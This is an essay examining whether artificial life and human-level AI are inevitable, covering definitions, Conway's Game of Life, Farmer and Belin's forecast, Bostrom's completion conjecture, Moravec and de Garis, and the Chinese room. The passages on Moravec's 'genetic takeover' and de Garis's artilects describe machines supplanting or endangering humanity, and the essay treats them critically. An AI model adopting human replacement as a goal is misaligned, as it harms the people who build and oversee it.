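# Are artificial life and strong AI inevitable? The argument, the forecasts and the choices left to societies

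## Artificial life, strong AI and the meanings of "inevitable"

Artificial life is the study and construction of man-made systems with the characteristic properties of living things. It developed alongside artificial intelligence (AI), which attempts something similar for thinking. A recurring prediction in both fields is that people will build living things, and machines as intelligent as themselves, whatever anyone now decides. Some artificial-life researchers were already talking this way when their field got its name in the late 1980s. *On Inevitability* (2026), an essay arguing against this prediction for AI, starts from the observation that belief in it is widespread.

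Whether the prediction holds depends on chemistry, computing, money and politics, and on what its terms mean. "Artificial life", "strong AI" and "inevitable" each have more than one meaning, and an argument that works for one meaning can fail for another.

### Life in software, robots and chemistry

Christopher Langton, a computer scientist, coined the phrase "artificial life" and organised the first workshop on the subject, at Los Alamos in New Mexico in 1987. He wanted the field because biologists have, in effect, only one example of life, since every known organism runs on carbon chemistry and shares a common descent. Nobody can tell from one example which features any living thing must have and which are accidents of what happened on Earth. Because aliens were unlikely to be available for study in the near future, as Langton observed in *Artificial Life*, the only way to get more examples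 was to make them. Biologists had studied "life-as-we-know-it", and he wanted to set it within the larger domain of "life-as-it-could-be". *From Text to Life* (2024), a paper on artificial life and large language models (the systems behind today's chatbots), still describes the discipline as having both aims: understanding existing life by imitating its processes, and building systems that might count as life whatever their material.

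Biologists have no agreed definition of life. *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (Boden, 1998) lists the properties that people usually mention, including self-organisation, growth, reproduction, adaptation, responsiveness to surroundings and metabolism, and adds that many biologists would include evolution. Because a system can have some of these properties and lack others, Langton, in *A New Definition of Artificial Life*, suggested a sliding scale from less to more "animate", on which a machine that copies itself but neither grows nor metabolises would rank partway up. Though convenient for research, the scale is awkward for prediction, since two people can agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether artificial life has arrived.

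Researchers sort the field by material. In his 2003 review, *Artificial life*, the philosopher Mark Bedau describes three branches, "soft", "hard" and "wet".

Soft artificial life exists in software. In Tierra, built by the biologist Thomas Ray, the "creatures" are short programs that copy themselves inside a computer's memory. Copying errors produce variants, and those that copy faster spread. Eventually parasites appear, which are programs too short to copy themselves that use a neighbour's copying instructions instead. Hard artificial life consists of physical devices, usually robots. Around the middle of the twentieth century, Grey Walter built an early example, a pair of mechanical "tortoises" named Elmer and Elsie. They ran on batteries, wandered over the floor and stopped periodically to recharge. Wet artificial life works with biochemicals. Its main goal is an artificial cell, assembled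 from non-living ingredients, that would maintain and copy itself. Nobody had made one when Bedau wrote.

*Conversable Complexity* (2026) still treats this division as standard, but proposes a fourth medium, groups of interacting software agents that run on language models.

### Strong and weak theses

The word "artificial" is ambiguous, as Silverman and Bullock's *Empiricism in Artificial Life* illustrates with two examples. Artificial light is real light that people produce, while artificial lime flavour tastes like lime but is not lime. The strong thesis of artificial life is that some artificial systems would really be alive, just as artificial light is really light. The weak thesis holds only that artificial systems are useful models for understanding life, which they could be even if they resembled it only as the flavouring resembles lime. Hardly anyone disputes the weak thesis. Physicists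 have a theory of what light is, so they can tell that a bulb and the sun produce the same thing, but biologists have no such theory of life to apply to an artificial system such as Tierra.

Usage varies, which can mislead. Boden reserves "strong A-Life" for creatures that exist only inside computers, so in her sense a living robot, or a living cell made by a chemist, would not confirm the strong thesis. The wider sense, which covers all three branches, suits a question about what people will build. If chemists assembled a living cell next year, the prediction of artificial life would have come true, even if some critics of the strong thesis are right that no program could ever be alive.

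The strong and weak labels came from the debate about AI, where the philosopher John Searle had introduced them. Strong AI in his sense is the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. Weak AI is the more cautious view that computer models help in studying the mind, much as they do with the weather or the economy, a comparison Searle drew in Scientific American in 1990. Searle disputed strong AI's claim about programs but never denied that a machine could think, because he considered the brain a thinking machine.

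Many people now use "strong AI" in a different sense, to mean a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level, often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* separates the question of whether machines can think at all from the question of whether their intelligence can approach or surpass ours. A program might outperform every human expert and, if Searle is right, still understand nothing, while a program that had a mind might not be very intelligent. Forecasters and investors mostly care what a machine can do, so when they predict strong AI, they mean the human-level kind. The prediction that a computer will one day be conscious is a different one, and success on tests of ability is not enough by itself to confirm it.

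### Building from the bottom up

Most traditional AI programs worked from the top down, with a central controller that had access to the state of the whole system and decided what to do next. Artificial-life researchers usually use bottom-up engineering. They specify simple parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, then run the system and observe how the whole behaves. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a minimal example.

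The "game" has no players. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either live or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonals. At every step all the cells change together under one rule:

- a live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise dies;
- a dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise stays dead.

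Here are five live cells (O) on an otherwise empty grid, and the four steps that follow.

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
```

At step 0 the topmost live cell has only one live neighbour, so it dies, and the cell at the left end of the row of three dies for the same reason. The other three live cells each have two or three live neighbours, so they survive. Two dead cells, the one at the left of the second row and the one directly under the middle of the row of three, have exactly three live neighbours and become live, which gives step 1. After three more steps the original shape is back, one square lower and one square to the right. On an otherwise empty grid it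 keeps travelling diagonally for ever.

Enthusiasts call this shape a glider. The rule covers only a cell and its eight neighbours, yet it produces a shape that moves. Bedau, in a handbook chapter also called *Artificial Life*, notes that a suitable starting pattern can use gliders as signals in logic circuits, and that one can even construct a universal Turing machine, a device able to carry out any computation. Living things tolerate far greater disruption, but changing a single cell often destroys this higher-level order, as he points out in the 2003 review.

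Langton concluded from systems like this one that it is very hard to work back from a complicated behaviour to the parts that produce it, but easy to make simple parts and see what they do. For some machines, there is no other way to find out how they will behave. Someone who builds from the bottom up does not need a finished theory of life or mind before making something that is alive or has a mind, so our ignorance of what life is does not show that nobody will create it. But the builder also cannot tell from the parts when the behaviour will appear, or whether it will, which weakens the case for inevitability.

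Bottom-up thinking is also much of what artificial life shares with cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, computer scientists, linguists and others. Cognitive scientists try to explain how thought arises from neurons, which do not think, and artificial-life researchers try to explain how life arises from molecules, which are not alive. In the 2003 review, Bedau cautions that emergence alone does not tie life to mind, since ice and steam also arise from molecules that are neither solid nor gaseous. He thinks adaptation is a better candidate for the link. Living populations keep adapting in open-ended ways, and many researchers regard the ability to cope with a complex and unpredictable environment as the mark of intelligence. If they are right, similar mechanisms may lie behind both life and intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further, arguing that the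 future of both AI and artificial life depends on closing the gap between non-living and living matter. Bedau predicts that, "if Brooks is right", the three branches will merge with one another and with cognitive science. It would therefore be rash to assume that achieving either artificial life or strong AI would also achieve the other.

### Four claims in one word

Calling artificial life or strong AI inevitable may mean only that it will happen *at some time in the future, however distant*. Langton states the strong claim this way when he says that we will "eventually" make life itself, and not only models of it. *On Inevitability* remarks that almost anything will happen on so long a timescale, including human extinction. That is an exaggeration, since many possible things never happen however long one waits, but the lack of a deadline is a real problem, because even a century without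 success would not refute the claim.

A second claim is that something will happen *unless a condition fails*, for instance that people will build human-level AI unless research stops. The strength of the claim depends on the condition. If the condition is that no asteroid destroys civilisation, the claim is almost an unconditional prediction. If it is that governments keep permitting the work, they still have a decision to make, and one can accept the claim and still argue about what they should permit. In conversation people tend to leave out the "unless" clause, which makes the claim sound much stronger than they have grounds for.

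Other claims say that something will happen within *N* years. *On Inevitability* suggests calling such an outcome "n-inevitable", so that a believer might hold AGI to be 5-inevitable and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to be 10-inevitable. The essay rejects both claims. Dated claims are useful because events can refute them. In *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution*, Farmer and Belin (1991) wrote that a new class of organisms was "likely" to emerge within "fifty to a hundred years", a passage that *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) reprints. A date alone makes a claim a forecast, which may already include a guess about what people will choose. It becomes a claim of dated inevitability only if the speaker adds that no choice made in those years could prevent the result.

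Calling something inevitable adds the claim that it will happen *whatever we do*. That is true of the sunrise but not, or not in the same way, of machines and synthetic cells, because somebody has to make them. If nobody on Earth builds a human-level machine, there will not be one, so the claim is false if "we" means everybody. It becomes plausible if "we" means one laboratory or one country, but it then assumes that enough of the others will carry on, which is a judgement about politics and competition more than about technology.

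The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould devised a thought experiment that shows what evidence for such a claim would look like. He imagined rewinding the history of life and replaying it repeatedly, with different accidents each time, to see what recurs. In Bedau's account, Gould expected every replay to turn out radically differently, while the philosopher Daniel Dennett expected intelligent, tool-making creatures in nearly all of them. Nobody had run even a computer version when Bedau wrote the handbook chapter, because no artificial system yet showed open-ended evolution, the kind that keeps producing new and more complex forms. Historians of technology have the same problem, because they cannot tell from a single history which inventions would have come anyway.

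To distinguish the claims, let B(*a*, *t*) mean that the thing exists by time *t* if people follow course of action *a*, and let *a\** be the course they will actually follow.

| Claim | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| At some time | B(*a\**, *t*) for some *t* |
| Unless a condition fails | for every *a* that meets the condition, B(*a*, *t*) for some *t* |
| Within N years | B(*a\**, N) |
| Whatever we do | for every *a*, B(*a*, *t*) for some *t* |
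| Within N years, whatever we do | for every *a*, B(*a*, N) |

Suppose that a town will build a second bridge over its river in 2190, after its council approves the bridge by a single vote. Then it is true today that the town will build the bridge someday, but false that it will do so within twenty years. It is also false that the town will build the bridge whatever anyone does, since one councillor could change the outcome by voting the other way. Similarly, a person can consistently believe that artificial organisms and human-level machines will exist one day, but not this decade, and that our decisions affect whether they ever do. The belief that they will exist one day also doesn't imply that anyone ought to start building them now.

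## The argument that they are inevitable

Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer in Santa Fe, predicted when artificial life would arrive and argued that it would come whether or not anyone chose to study it. Their paper is the fullest early statement of that argument. They wrote it for a symposium to mark the sixtieth birthday of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who had asked the speakers where present efforts would lead in fifty to a hundred years, which challenges mattered most, and what people ought to be thinking about but were not. Artificial life was their answer to each question. In *Artificial Life*, a book on the new field, Steven Levy (1992) wrote that their abstract was perhaps as striking as any description of a technology at Los Alamos since the atomic bomb.

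### Viruses, pigs and lunar mines

To say how something artificial might be alive, the two had to say what life is. They found no single property that defines living things, since every candidate either included things that aren't alive or excluded something that obviously is. They instead offered eight properties and applied them to the computer viruses of the day.

| Property | Explanation | A computer virus in 1990 |
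|---|---|---|
| A pattern in space and time, not a particular piece of matter | Our bodies replace most of their cells, and we survive | A pattern on a disk or in memory |
| Self-reproduction, by the organism or a relative | Mules are alive but sterile | Copies itself to other computers |
| A stored description of itself | Natural organisms keep theirs in DNA | Stores its own code |
| Metabolism | Biological viruses borrow their host's | Borrows the computer's |
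| Functional interaction with the surroundings | Organisms respond to changes or anticipate them | Senses changes in the computer and responds so as to spread |
| Interdependence of parts | Half a rock is a smaller rock; half an organism is usually dead | Dies if someone erases part of its program |
| Stability under small disturbances | Organisms keep their form in a noisy world | Withstands slight electrical noise, but rarely a change to its program |
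| Ability to evolve | Belongs to a lineage, not to an individual | Evolves mainly through human programmers |

They left out growth, because mountains, rust and garbage dumps also grow. They called the list "far from adequate" and, like Langton, treated being alive as a matter of degree. They thought a computer virus had every property on the list except possibly the last two, and they expected someone to eventually produce a virus with a robust ability to evolve.

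Genetic engineering was their other example. In a loose sense, people have made artificial organisms ever since they began breeding animals, but the animals they breed stay close to natural forms. Genetic engineers could alter the genome directly. They had made bacteria that protect plants from frost, and pigs with altered growth hormone, which gave better meat but were so unhealthy that Farmer and Belin called them "unviable freaks". Making life from non-living chemicals was a separate route, and several crucial problems with it remained unsolved.

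The easy answer to when artificial life would arrive, they wrote, was that "it has already happened". They granted that computer viruses and engineered organisms would not exist without humans to create them, but replied that many natural organisms cannot exist without other organisms either.

This part of the case proves less than it seems to. If a computer virus or an engineered bacterium counts as artificial life, then artificial life already exists and there is nothing left to predict. The prediction that people care about is that artificial lineages will evolve on their own, far beyond what their makers designed. A computer virus cannot evolve on its own, and an engineered bacterium can do so only because it inherited the ability, along with nearly everything else about it, from a natural cell. If life is a matter of degree, success near the bottom of the scale is some evidence that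 people can get higher, but it does not show how much higher.

Farmer and Belin make the claim of inevitability in only a few lines. They first write that they "suspect" artificial life will emerge for economic reasons. In the next sentence they call it "unavoidable because of the economic incentives", and in the one after that they write that "the imperative is quite clear", although the timetable and the mechanism are not. Their confidence grows faster than their evidence, which consists of examples. NASA had sponsored a study of machines that would mine aluminium on the Moon, copy themselves and catapult metal into orbit to build a space station. According to the study, landing 100 metric tons would be enough to start, and the return on that investment had almost no limit because the machines would multiply. On Earth, factories were already producing Macintosh computers with hardly any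 human intervention. Farmer and Belin expected useful tools to become more lifelike by stages, without a dramatic moment.

One of Farmer and Belin's own examples counts against inevitability. Smaller people would need less food and space, so a shorter human race would put less strain on the planet, but they asked who would be the first to volunteer. They expected plenty of volunteers, however, for more intelligent children. A technology can therefore benefit everyone together and still not be adopted, because adoption depends on the incentives of particular parents, customers and companies. This limits the economic argument to artificial organisms that are profitable for their makers. A mining company wants machines that mine, but it is far less obvious that it wants machines that mutate and compete with one another, and it might well pay extra for machines that did neither. Much of Farmer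 and Belin's case depends on whether they were right that useful software would have to become adaptable and able to add to itself, and that economic and political pressure would push it in that direction.

They also described how artificial life might appear as an infestation, without customers or anyone else wanting it. Wherever a medium can hold large amounts of information, they suggested, patterns appear that copy themselves by taking over its resources. They compared computer networks to agar, the jelly on which biologists grow bacteria.

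People lacked understanding. Biologists could expect to read and edit genomes fairly easily before long, but genes interact in ways that made the effect of a given change very hard to predict. Programmers did not know how to write software that learns from experience, writes other programs, pursues goals in poorly specified environments and still works after small changes. Farmer and Belin wrote that stable, self-reproducing artificial life "only awaits a few conceptual breakthroughs" and so should fully emerge by the middle of the twenty-first century. Yet in the preceding paragraph they had said it was unclear whether a few broad breakthroughs would be enough or whether researchers would need a long series of piecemeal discoveries, which could cause significant delays.

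They ended by calling artificial life "an inevitability that we must shape and set in motion in the proper direction". The phrase is odd because something inevitable does not need to be set in motion. They also hoped that treaties would suppress military uses before these appeared, which assumes that people can prevent some kinds of artificial life. The position is consistent if they meant that artificial life was unavoidable "in one form or another", as they had put it when introducing the economic claim, but that its form was still open. They admitted that they had been deliberately provocative and might be wrong about the future.

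### Four premises

The version below puts Farmer and Belin's case in order, since they did not lay it out step by step, and extends it to strong AI, here meaning human-level AI.

1. Life and human-level minds are physically possible to build.
2. The techniques for building them exist or are within reach.
3. Someone will always have the motive and the means.
4. Nobody can stop all of those who do.

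Therefore people will build them.

The idea that life is a pattern, whatever it is made of, supports the premise about physical possibility. Computer viruses, genetic engineering and the small number of breakthroughs still needed support the premise about techniques, and economic incentives support the premise about motive. The 1990 paper offers little support for the premise that nobody can stop everyone, beyond a warning that self-reproducing weapons, once in place, might be impossible to dismantle.

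The computer scientist Hugo de Garis filled the gap in the argument at about the same time. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) used "artilect", short for artificial intellect, to mean a machine that might become vastly more intelligent than people. He thought such machines might be feasible in 20 to 50 years, and that the world was unlikely to have a government able to enforce a ban by then. Meanwhile, each military power would argue that stopping was too dangerous, because the other side might build smarter robot soldiers. But de Garis also thought the danger gave people a very strong reason to establish a skeleton world government within a generation, and that this might be less naive than it sounded. His version of the premise is therefore only that nobody can yet stop everyone from building artilects.

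The premises support different senses of "inevitable". Every sense requires physical possibility, but possibility alone establishes none of them. Paving the Sahara is physically possible, but nobody expects it to happen. If the techniques are within reach, people will succeed if they keep trying, and if "within reach" means within a definite number of years, the premise also gives a date by which they will succeed. A lasting motive is a reason to think they will keep trying. Together these premises support the claim that people will build artificial life or strong AI *unless a condition fails*, namely that nobody stops them. Only the premise that nobody can stop everyone bears on the claim that it will happen *whatever we do*.

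Even with that premise, the argument depends heavily on the word "always". Showing that something will happen whatever people do requires showing that the motive would survive every course they might take, including those where governments tax the work heavily, customers refuse the products or engineers lose interest. Companies want these machines today, which is evidence about the course people are actually on. In the earlier notation, it supports B(*a\**, *t*), while the stronger claim requires B(*a*, *t*) for every *a*.

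### What the premises multiply to

The argument succeeds only if all four premises are true together. The probability of that is a product:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1, 2 and 3)

Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident in each of the four premises. The product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561, or about 66 per cent, which leaves roughly one chance in three that the argument fails somewhere. To be 90 per cent confident in the whole argument, the same person would need to be about 97.4 per cent confident in each premise, and to be 99 per cent confident, about 99.75 per cent. Someone who gives 99 per cent to each of the first two premises, which concern the science, but 80 per cent to each of the two about people, ends up with about 63 per cent.

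Anyone estimating the probability of a premise has to assume that the earlier premises are true, because the premises are connected. If the techniques are cheap, for example, more people can afford them and inspectors will find it harder to catch everyone. A person might give "nobody can stop everyone" only 60 per cent taken alone, but 90 per cent on the assumption that a small laboratory could do the work. Multiplying the stand-alone figures would then make the argument look weaker than it is. A critic can also unfairly make almost any prediction look doubtful by splitting the argument into many steps. Twenty steps at 95 per cent each multiply to 36 per cent.

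The probability that artificial life or strong AI will ever exist is higher than 66 per cent, because people might build them even if one of the premises were false. For example, the first three premises might hold while governments had the power to stop everyone. With the same figures, the probability of this case is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7 per cent. If there is an even chance that governments would use their power, the probability that people build the machines rises by half of this 7 per cent, to about 69 per cent. The machines are therefore more likely to exist than to be inevitable, because governments that could prevent them might let the work go on.

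### The technological completion conjecture

A more general version of the argument does not depend on particular customers or generals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, called it the technological completion conjecture. He wrote that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease".

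Bostrom restricted the conjecture to important, basic technological capabilities, so it could hold even if some possible gadget were never built. Making living things and making minds would presumably qualify, if they are possible. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, an encyclopedia-style entry, leaves out this restriction and paraphrases the conjecture as covering all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow.

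His reason is that progress in one area spills over into others. Funding decisions can speed up one capability and delay another. But as long as research continues broadly, he suggests, people will either reach the neglected capability by an indirect route, or better instruments and understanding will make the direct route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds. The order in which people pursue capabilities would then not affect which ones they eventually gain.

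Under this conjecture, the ability to build human-level machines will arrive at some unspecified date unless scientific and technological development ends. That condition is hard to break, because pausing a single line of research would not count as ending development. If the conjecture is true, a ban on building human-level machines would only delay the ability to build them, as long as the rest of science continued.

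Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too difficult for people ever to develop, or people might be able to develop one and never do so, even though research elsewhere continued. A permanent ban that worked would be an example of the second. His account of how neglected capabilities get developed anyway doesn't quite rule this out, because anyone who takes an interest can enter a neglected field, while inspectors and courts guard a prohibited one. But if general progress keeps making the forbidden step easier, the authorities have to keep catching smaller and smaller efforts forever. The conjecture is as plausible as the assumption that they would eventually miss one.

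The conjecture is also about capability, and Bostrom says outright that obtaining a capability does not imply using it. A country can know how to make a nuclear weapon and have none. Likewise, a civilisation could fulfil the conjecture by learning how to make artificial organisms and then decide not to make any, or not to let them out of the laboratory. Bostrom also allows that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time and place, or not at all, leaving only a slow trickle of inventions. The conjecture is compatible with these alternatives because it sets no timetable.

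### Machines as the next stage of evolution

In the other variant, artificial life and strong AI are the next step in a process that began long before humans. This idea is older than computers. George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997) takes its title and outlook from an essay that the novelist Samuel Butler published in 1863. The best-known modern version is in *Mind Children*, by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University.

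Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, describes a series of ever faster ways of gathering information. Darwinian evolution took some three billion years to find the contents of our DNA by trying variants and discarding most of them. It eventually produced nervous systems that could learn, which is faster because an animal can try a new behaviour without growing a new body. Some animals then began to pass on discoveries by example, and people did so through language. Information machinery sped up culture further. He estimated that machines had gone from the mental complexity of bacteria to that of insects during the twentieth century. Once they matched humans, they would design smarter successors.

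In *Mind Children*, Moravec called the end of this series a "genetic takeover". Machines would maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture would carry on without human biology, and our DNA would be "out of a job". A few years later, in *The Age of Robots*, he described how economic competition would bring this about. Robots would replace human workers almost everywhere, and the machines that did the mining and heavy engineering would diversify into an ecology of artificial life more varied than the natural one. Moravec also assumes here that strong AI and artificial life would arrive as a single event.

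Farmer and Belin made a similar argument alongside their economic one. They took from the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer the idea that Darwinian evolution is one case of a general tendency of matter to organise itself, though they admitted that nobody had a good general theory of this. They added that artificial organisms would evolve faster than natural ones because their designers could pass on improvements deliberately. Lamarck wrongly believed that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked young, but an organism that understood genetic engineering could pass on such changes to its offspring.

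De Garis also wrote of artilects as the next major phase in evolution, though for him the question was whether to *allow* them. His later paper *The Artilect War* sets out the views of the "Cosmists", his name for those who would favour building artilects. They hold that building them is "the next step up the evolutionary ladder" and will be "inevitable, because we will choose to do it", since curiosity and striving are in our genes. There can be good reasons to predict a choice, but an outcome that depends on our choice is not bound to happen whatever we do. When de Garis asked his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that the machines might wipe it out, they usually split between 60–40 and 40–60. A determined minority might still be enough to build them, but such an even split makes it hard to believe that human nature settles the matter.

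Some people still describe advanced AI as a stage that humanity has to pass through. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls the coming period "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not be ‘Mature’ Enough for Advanced AI*). He grants, however, that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines.

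The main objection to the evolutionary version is that evolution has no set direction, so there is no next stage for machines to occupy. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants in current conditions, and sometimes that is the simpler form, as with the parasites in Tierra. The writer Kevin Kelly objects in the same way to the common picture of intelligence as a single scale, with small animals low down, geniuses near the top and AI bound to pass them. He calls this model "mythical, like the ladder of evolution".

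*Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an essay in The New Atlantis, says that Moravec and his allies regard human beings as the product of chance alone, yet expect to give evolution a purpose. It describes this expectation as a kind of faith. It also argues that it makes little evolutionary sense for a species to help bring about its own replacement. The essay recalls Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which the inhabitants consider that machines may be the next stage of evolution and destroy most of their machines.

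Defenders can answer by dropping the idea of evolution as a ladder and arguing only that information accumulates. A process can have a direction without having a goal, as a river does. Bostrom points out that useful information has tended to build up over generations, so that each starts with more advanced technology than the last. He acknowledges that some regions have stagnated or gone backwards for long periods, but considers the overall pattern unmistakable. This argument doesn't depend on biology favouring intelligence. Moravec's series is also more convincing as a claim that faster methods of gathering and passing on information tend to overtake slower ones.

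The answer works, but it weakens the argument. Technological capability accumulates in general, and a general trend does not imply that any particular machine will be built, still less that machines must replace the people who made them. The trend also continues only while people keep developing what they know and passing it on, which is the condition in the completion conjecture. Without its ladder, the evolutionary version adds little to the conjecture, and it still needs someone to take the last step. Moravec came close to conceding this in *Mind Children*, where he wrote that evolution is "blind to the future" but that human beings have acquired partial sight and can guide it "if we choose".

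## Whether life and mind can be built at all

The argument for inevitability starts from the premise that living things and human-level minds can physically be built. If that is false, no amount of money or rivalry will produce them. Most researchers in artificial life and AI accept the premise, and many make the stronger claim that a computer with the right program would be enough.

### Organisation and material

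The stronger belief comes from functionalism, the view that a thing is alive, or has a mind, because of what its parts do and how they fit together, whatever it is made of. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* (Rennard, 2004) compares this to transport, which cars, planes and roller skates all provide. Sorting a list is a more exact example. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) notes that brains, computers, water pipes and groups of people can all do it.

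The argument from functionalism runs as follows.

1. Organisms and brains are physical systems.
2. They live or think because of their organisation.
3. Another material can have the same organisation.

Therefore something built from that material would live or think.

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that organisms and brains are physical. The claim that their organisation is what makes them alive or gives them minds is functionalism. The claim that other materials could support the same organisation is easy to overlook. It is a question for chemists and engineers, and the answer depends on the material, since nobody could build a working cell out of gravel, for example.

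At the second artificial-life workshop, Steen Rasmussen presented a deliberately provocative argument, reproduced by Rennard, that life in a computer is possible. He reasoned that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, that life is a physical process, and that there are criteria for telling living things from non-living ones. Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, since a computer can also simulate digestion without digesting anything. Rasmussen needs the further claim that a good enough simulation of life is alive, which functionalism is supposed to supply. He added that an artificial organism's world would be as real to it as ours is to us, but this assumes that the simulation already contains an organism able to perceive that world.

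The premise that life and mind can be built requires far fewer assumptions if builders use nature's own materials. Existing cells already assemble new ones from lifeless molecules. If chemists put the same molecules in the same arrangement, the result would live, unless life requires something non-physical. The same goes for a brain, though building one would be far harder. In this weak form, the premise is about as safe as any claim about an unbuilt thing can be, and the serious disputes are about whether life and mind can be built in computers.

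### Simulated life

The theoretical biologist Claus Emmeche denies that any computer simulation could become actual life. Thiel, Bergmann and Grey summarise his two main reasons in *A Case for Investigating the Ethics of Artificial Life*. The first is that life needs a material basis, while a simulation is a merely formal process. The second is that simulations depend on people's models of biology, which are limited and may be wrong. In the proceedings of the first workshop, Howard Pattee, a physicist who turned to theoretical biology, similarly distinguished a simulation, whose symbols stand for something else, from a realisation, a material thing that performs the function itself. On this view, a more accurate simulation of life is still only a description of it, just as an improved flight simulator still does not fly.

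Functionalists can reply that a running program is material too. The creatures in Tierra are patterns of charge in a real memory, and when one spreads, another loses real space. Whether a simulation of something is also an instance of it depends on the thing. A simulated addition gives the actual sum, whereas simulated rain doesn't make anything wet. The two sides therefore disagree about whether life is more like addition or rain, and neither can show that it is right without an accepted theory of life. Emmeche's point about fallible models is weaker. A mistaken model of a bacterium is a poor guide to bacteria, but the strong thesis is only that the program would be alive, which it could be without resembling anything on Earth.

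Silverman and Bullock explain why the burden of proof nevertheless falls on the programmers. Neuroscientists use magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt small areas of healthy brains, and treat the effects as evidence about brain damage. They start with something that is unquestionably a brain and argue that the pulse doesn't alter it in other ways that matter. Artificial insemination likewise starts with a real egg and real sperm. An artificial-life programmer starts with a blank computer, which nobody thinks is alive, so the programming has to supply all of the life. Silverman and Bullock call this kind of preparation "substantive, and hence suspicious". Their suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the programmer must fail.

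The other main objection is that living things metabolise. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger observed that an organism avoids decaying into an inert equilibrium by eating, drinking and breathing. In *This life* (Patel, 1997), a report from an artificial-life conference, the philosopher Mike Wheeler said that some people think a living thing must have a complex internal system that budgets energy and maintains the body. He could not yet see such a system in any artificial creature, but did not rule one out.

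Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made this idea more precise with autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes the components that keep the network running and separate it from its surroundings. A cell, for example, makes the proteins that build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the proteins together. Maturana and Varela held that a system is alive if and only if it does this "in the physical space". Tierra's programs copy themselves, but they don't meet this condition because they never build or repair the memory chips they occupy, and they receive electricity regardless of what they do.

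The definition behind this objection also includes things that are plainly not alive. Rennard's example is Bénard cells, the regular patterns of circulation that appear in a thin layer of liquid heated from below. Theorists can exclude them by also requiring a stored self-description, but Rennard considers this addition ad hoc. A definition that needs such an addition to exclude heated liquid is not a very secure reason for excluding software. Other biologists define life by evolution. Ernst Mayr counted any population with multiplication, heredity and variation as alive, and Tierra's programs have all three.

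"Metabolism" is also ambiguous, as Boden showed in the paper on whether life requires it. If it means only depending on energy, software qualifies. If it means that each creature stores and uses its own supply of energy, software doesn't qualify but some robots could. If it means that a body builds and maintains itself through complex exchanges of energy, robots without biochemistry don't qualify either.

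A synthetic cell would meet even the most demanding of these conditions. It would be made of matter, take in food and build its own membrane, so the objection that a program only describes life would not apply to it. Emmeche himself accepts that life not based on carbon is conceivable. The objections to software life therefore do not weaken the wider prediction of artificial life.

### The Chinese room

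In 1980, John Searle published his objection to strong AI, meaning a program that really has a mind. He imagined a person who reads no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in a language she knows. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. She matches the shapes of the characters to those in the book, copies out the shapes the rules prescribe and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a fluent speaker, yet she understands none of the Chinese. A computer running the same program does only what she does, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

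According to the *systems reply*, the person is only one part of the system, and the whole system of person, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that if she memorised the book and worked outdoors, she would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply respond that one computer can simulate a second with different data and abilities, so her failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that nothing she is running understands it.

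According to the *robot reply*, words get their meaning from contact with things, so the program should control a robot with cameras and arms. Searle objected that the camera's signals would reach the person in the room as more symbols to shuffle. His objection is a good answer to anyone who thinks a camera is enough, but it relies on the same intuition as before, that nothing in a room full of symbols could understand.

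The *brain simulator reply* is a stronger challenge to that intuition. It concerns a program that simulates every neuron in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle responded by imagining a person who operates the valves in a system of water pipes arranged like those neurons, and he still found no understanding there. But individual neurons don't understand Chinese either. Searle held that brains have causal powers that a program lacks, much as a simulated stomach lacks a real stomach's power to digest pizza. He did not identify those powers, so engineers cannot check whether a given machine has them.

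Paul and Patricia Churchland replied to John Searle's Chinese room argument in 1990 with a parody. A man in a dark room waves a magnet about, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. Light does consist of them, but he would have to wave the magnet hundreds of trillions of times a second to see any. Similarly, someone working by hand through a program as complex as a human mind might need many lifetimes to produce a single answer, so our sense that nothing in the process understands may be poor evidence.

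Philosophers still disagree about the Chinese room, one of the most discussed objections to the idea that minds are computations. The prediction of human-level AI does not depend on settling that dispute, because the thought experiment assumes that the room gives excellent answers and so cannot show that no program could give them. It also does not show, as Searle accepted, that no machine could think. Rennard mentions an argument that the Chinese room does not apply to artificial life.

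### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

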